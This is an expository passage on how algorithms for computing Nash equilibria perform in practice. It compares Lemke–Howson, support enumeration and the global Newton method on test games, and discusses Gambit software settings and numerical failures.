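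Porter and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates many types of games from the economics and computer science literature. They tested 100 games with 300 strategies per player from each of 24 types, including pricing games, location games and covariance games. Support enumeration had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson on every type. It solved more games on several types and fewer only on location games, where the difference was six. On random games, it solved all instances up to 1000 × 1000, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600 strategies per player and failed on some with 100.

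Part of the difference is due to the software. Gambit always dropped the label of row 1, and its numerical routines were slower than the commercial linear programming solver that support enumeration used. Porter and colleagues judged that the solver alone could not explain the gap. The parallel version of Lemke–Howson did much better than the original on most types of games but still performed worse than support enumeration.

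Most GAMUT games have a pure equilibrium, which support enumeration finds in its first round. Pure equilibria are rare when the correlation ρ is negative, and both algorithms slowed quite suddenly as ρ fell, support enumeration between 0 and −0.3 and Lemke–Howson at values about 0.3 higher. At ρ = −0.9, neither solved any 300 × 300 game within the time limit. Boodaghians and colleagues construct hard games by hiding a hard game in a similar random, nearly zero-sum background. Their theorem does not apply to covariance games, because these contain no hidden game.

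Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, extended the tests to types of games that rarely have pure equilibria. One was Colonel Blotto, in which two players distribute soldiers over several hills that they value differently. They gave Lemke–Howson and support enumeration 15 minutes per game on 3.3 GHz Intel processors. Neither could solve most of the 1000 × 1000 games without pure equilibria.

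In ranking games, players choose a costly effort and the better score wins a prize. The equilibria of these games have medium-sized supports. Support enumeration was impractical on them, but Lemke–Howson solved them with a linear number of pivots. So the earlier advantage of support enumeration came largely from the choice of test games.

Approximate methods handled larger games. The best of them, a descent algorithm by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, guarantees only that neither player can gain more than 0.3393 by switching strategies, but on 2000 × 2000 games the possible gain was usually at most 0.01. Its worst result on any test game was 0.14, on a Blotto game. Fearnley and colleagues suggested stopping Lemke–Howson after a fixed number of pivots and measuring how good an approximation the current pair of strategies is, but did not test this.

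### Timings with more than two players

Most published timings of the global Newton method are for games with three or more players, where Lemke–Howson does not apply. Govindan and Wilson reported computational experience with the method when they introduced it in 2003. Porter and colleagues timed a faster implementation by Ben Blum and Christian Shelton on games with six players and five strategies each, which have 15,625 outcomes and 93,750 payoffs.

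Their support enumeration had a lower median time than global Newton on all 22 types of games, again because many games had pure equilibria. But global Newton's running time varied little with the correlation between the players' payoffs, much less than support enumeration's did. With six players and seven or eight strategies each, global Newton solved no random game within 30 minutes, while support enumeration solved most of them. A six-player game with eight strategies each has about 1.6 million payoffs.

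Blum and colleagues solved games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbors, such as a game where landowners along a road choose what to build. They ran 20 games of each size on a 3 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Using the structure of the payoffs, they found equilibria of games with up to 45 players and three strategies each. A full payoff table for such a game would have 3⁴⁵ outcomes, about 3 × 10²¹. No player could gain more than 10⁻¹² by deviating from the computed strategies.

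The time per step grew with the cube of the number of players, as the theory predicts, but the number of steps varied with the game and the bonus vector. In 29% of the games, the program stopped making progress and had to restart with a new random bonus vector. These games needed 2.2 restarts on average, and some of the largest games needed eight or nine.

Restarts can also help find more equilibria. On games with players arranged in a ring, Blum and colleagues ran the program ten times per game from different random starts. In small games, further runs soon stopped finding new equilibria, but in large games almost every run found a different one, so ten runs probably found only a small share of the equilibria.

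### Why random games are easy and constructed games hard

The 20 × 20 game of Savani and von Stengel has the same number of payoffs as the random games that Codenotti and colleagues solved, usually in fewer than 35 pivots. On the constructed game, the results depend on how the program chooses the label:

| Choice of missing label | Pivots |
|---|---|
| Worst label | 2,178,308 |
| Best label, if known in advance | 3,192 |
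| All 40 labels in parallel | at most 127,680 |
| Ten pivots for each label, then the last label to its end | 832,432 |

Both heuristics fail here because no label has a short path. The capped version uses 390 pivots on the first 39 labels and then follows the last label's path for 832,042 steps. The shortest path also grows exponentially with the size of the game, so a better order of labels would not avoid this growth.

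These results are consistent with the short paths on random games, because a random draw is extremely unlikely to produce anything like the constructed game. That game is nondegenerate, so all games close enough to it have equally long paths, and a random draw has a positive probability of producing one of them. But all 800 payoffs would have to fall in the right ranges. If each range covered a tenth of the possible values, the probability would be 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, and even a path of two million steps would have no noticeable effect on the average.

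The long paths in the constructed games also depend on very small differences between payoffs. Fearnley and colleagues left these games out of their tests because almost all payoffs are close to 0 after rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1. The 30 × 30 game has a pair of pure strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁰ by deviating. Noise of one part in a thousand would be much larger than the differences that make the path long. The trigonometric version of the construction has better-behaved payoffs, but only for small games. Games that stay hard under noise need a different construction, such as the one by Boodaghians and colleagues.

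Average performance on uniformly random games is therefore a poor predictor of performance on games from an application. Covariance games are also random, but Lemke–Howson performs poorly on them at sizes where uniformly random games are manageable. The support sizes of the equilibria seem to matter more than whether the payoffs are random.

### Current software

Gambit has separate programs for the two methods, and the one for Lemke–Howson is gambit-lcp. The version that Codenotti and colleagues modified in 2008 listed all equilibria reachable from the artificial equilibrium by changing labels and had no option for following a single path.

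The global Newton program is gambit-gnm. Gambit bases it on Gametracer, the code by Blum and Shelton, and users can supply bonus vectors or have the program draw them at random. Several settings control how the program follows the path:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Value of λ at which the program stops looking for more equilibria | −10 |
| Steps between two changes of support | 100 |
| Steps between two Newton corrections | 3 |
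| Maximum number of iterations in one correction | 10 |

More steps make the program slower but less likely to lose the path. The end value of −10 is safe if the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player's bonuses differ from one another by at least 0.1. At λ = −10, each player's strategy with the smallest bonus then has an advantage of at least 1 over that player's other strategies, which no payoff difference can outweigh. The equilibrium is unique from there on, so the path cannot turn back. If two of a player's bonuses are closer together, the path might return to λ = 0 after the program has stopped, and the program would miss an equilibrium.

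In *pygambit.nash.gnm_solve*, the Gambit Project's Python version of this program, the default bonus vector has a 1 for each player's first strategy and 0 for all others. With this vector, finding the first equilibrium on the path is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. The program rejects any vector in which two of a player's strategies tie for the largest bonus.

It therefore also rejects the Lemke–Howson bonus, which gives one player nothing. A close approximation gives that player a very small bonus on one strategy. In the 3 × 2 example, the vector (0, 1, 0) for the rows and (0.51, 0.49) for the columns amounts to a bonus of 1 on row 2 and 0.02 on column 4.

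For games with three or more players, Gambit also offers the polymatrix approximation, a simplicial method and the logit method. In 2016 Turocy called the logit program the most reliable way to compute one equilibrium of such a game. He attributed this to the time he had spent on the code, not to any theoretical advantage.

### How a program loses the path

When the path is curved, as it is with three or more players, a step that is too long can put the program on the wrong curve. In Turocy's three-player example, the first player is indifferent when

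(2y − 1)(12w − 3) = c,

where y and w are the probabilities with which the other two players use their first strategies and c depends on the bonuses. If c is 0.0001, the solutions form two separate surfaces. On one of them y is above 1/2 and w is above 1/4, and on the other both are below. The path has to stay on one surface as long as c is positive.

Suppose the path is at y = 0.55 and w = 0.25008, and y is falling. The true path must soon bend so that w rises and y stays above 1/2. A program that takes a long step along the tangent, to y = 0.45, arrives at w = 0.25025. The error in the first player's condition is only 0.0004, in a game where that player's payoffs go up to 9. The closest point that satisfies the condition is at w = 0.24992, on the other surface. The correction therefore moves the program to the wrong surface and leaves no visible error, whereas ten shorter steps would have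 followed the bend.

After such a jump, the program may be on a curve that never reaches λ = 0, such as a closed loop. Blum and colleagues check for this by recording the combination of supports on each piece of the path and restarting if one recurs. With two players, a repetition proves that something has gone wrong, because the path can contain only one straight segment for each combination of supports. With three or more, a correct curve can pass through the same combination twice, so the test sometimes restarts a correct run.

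A lost path wastes time and can cause the program to miss equilibria, but it need not produce a false result, because checking a proposed equilibrium takes only a few multiplications. Fearnley and colleagues checked all their results in exact arithmetic, including those from floating-point programs.

In *Computing Equilibria of N-Player Games with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2008), Govindan and Wilson divide the space into small cells and follow a discrete version of the global Newton path through them, instead of a curve, to an ε-approximate equilibrium. They then reduce ε step by step until the result is accurate enough.

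Programs for two-player games can fail too. Li and colleagues tested the Lemke–Howson program in Nashpy on 40 random 10 × 10 games and on other types of games. It often failed to return valid strategies, even for the 10 × 10 games, because of overflow, meaning numbers too large for the computer's number format. Using 128-bit numbers did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues had first suspected ties, but perturbing the payoffs seldom helped.

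Such failures are typical of integer pivoting that omits the division by the previous pivot element. Without this division, the numbers can double in length with every pivot in the same table. Starting from two-digit payoffs, they can exceed the range of 64-bit floating-point numbers after eight pivots and that of 128-bit numbers after twelve. The program of Codenotti and colleagues divides at every pivot and handled games a hundred times as wide, so the failure on 10 × 10 games was a fault of one program and not of the algorithm.

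### Ties in practice

When ratios tie, the minimum ratio test in Codenotti and colleagues' program picks the first. This is harmless for random payoffs, where ties have probability zero, but in structured games it can make the algorithm cycle forever. Fearnley and colleagues therefore added the lexicographic rule before they used the program on their own collection.

Removing weakly dominated strategies before running the algorithm is common and can also change the result. These strategies are never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. The Lemke–Howson program that Porter and colleagues timed removed them first. In the 2 × 2 game where both players receive 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, this removes the bottom row and the right column, and with them the equilibrium in the bottom right cell.

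Numerical output can also hide ties. The documentation of gambit-gnm includes a run on a game from a 1975 article by Selten. The program reports one equilibrium in which the first player's probabilities are 1, 0 and 2.99905 × 10⁻¹², and the second player's are 0.5 and 0.5. If the tiny number stands for zero, the first player uses one strategy and the second uses two. This is impossible in a nondegenerate game, so the game must be degenerate, and the reported equilibrium may be one point of a continuum. A user who takes the tiny number literally would count two strategies for each player and see nothing unusual.

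On Turocy's game with a continuum of equilibria, the global Newton program stopped just before λ = 0. The polymatrix program returned the profile in which all three players use their first strategies, which is not an equilibrium because the first player would gain 3 by switching. The logit program approached a point on the continuum. None of the three programs indicated that the game has infinitely many equilibria.
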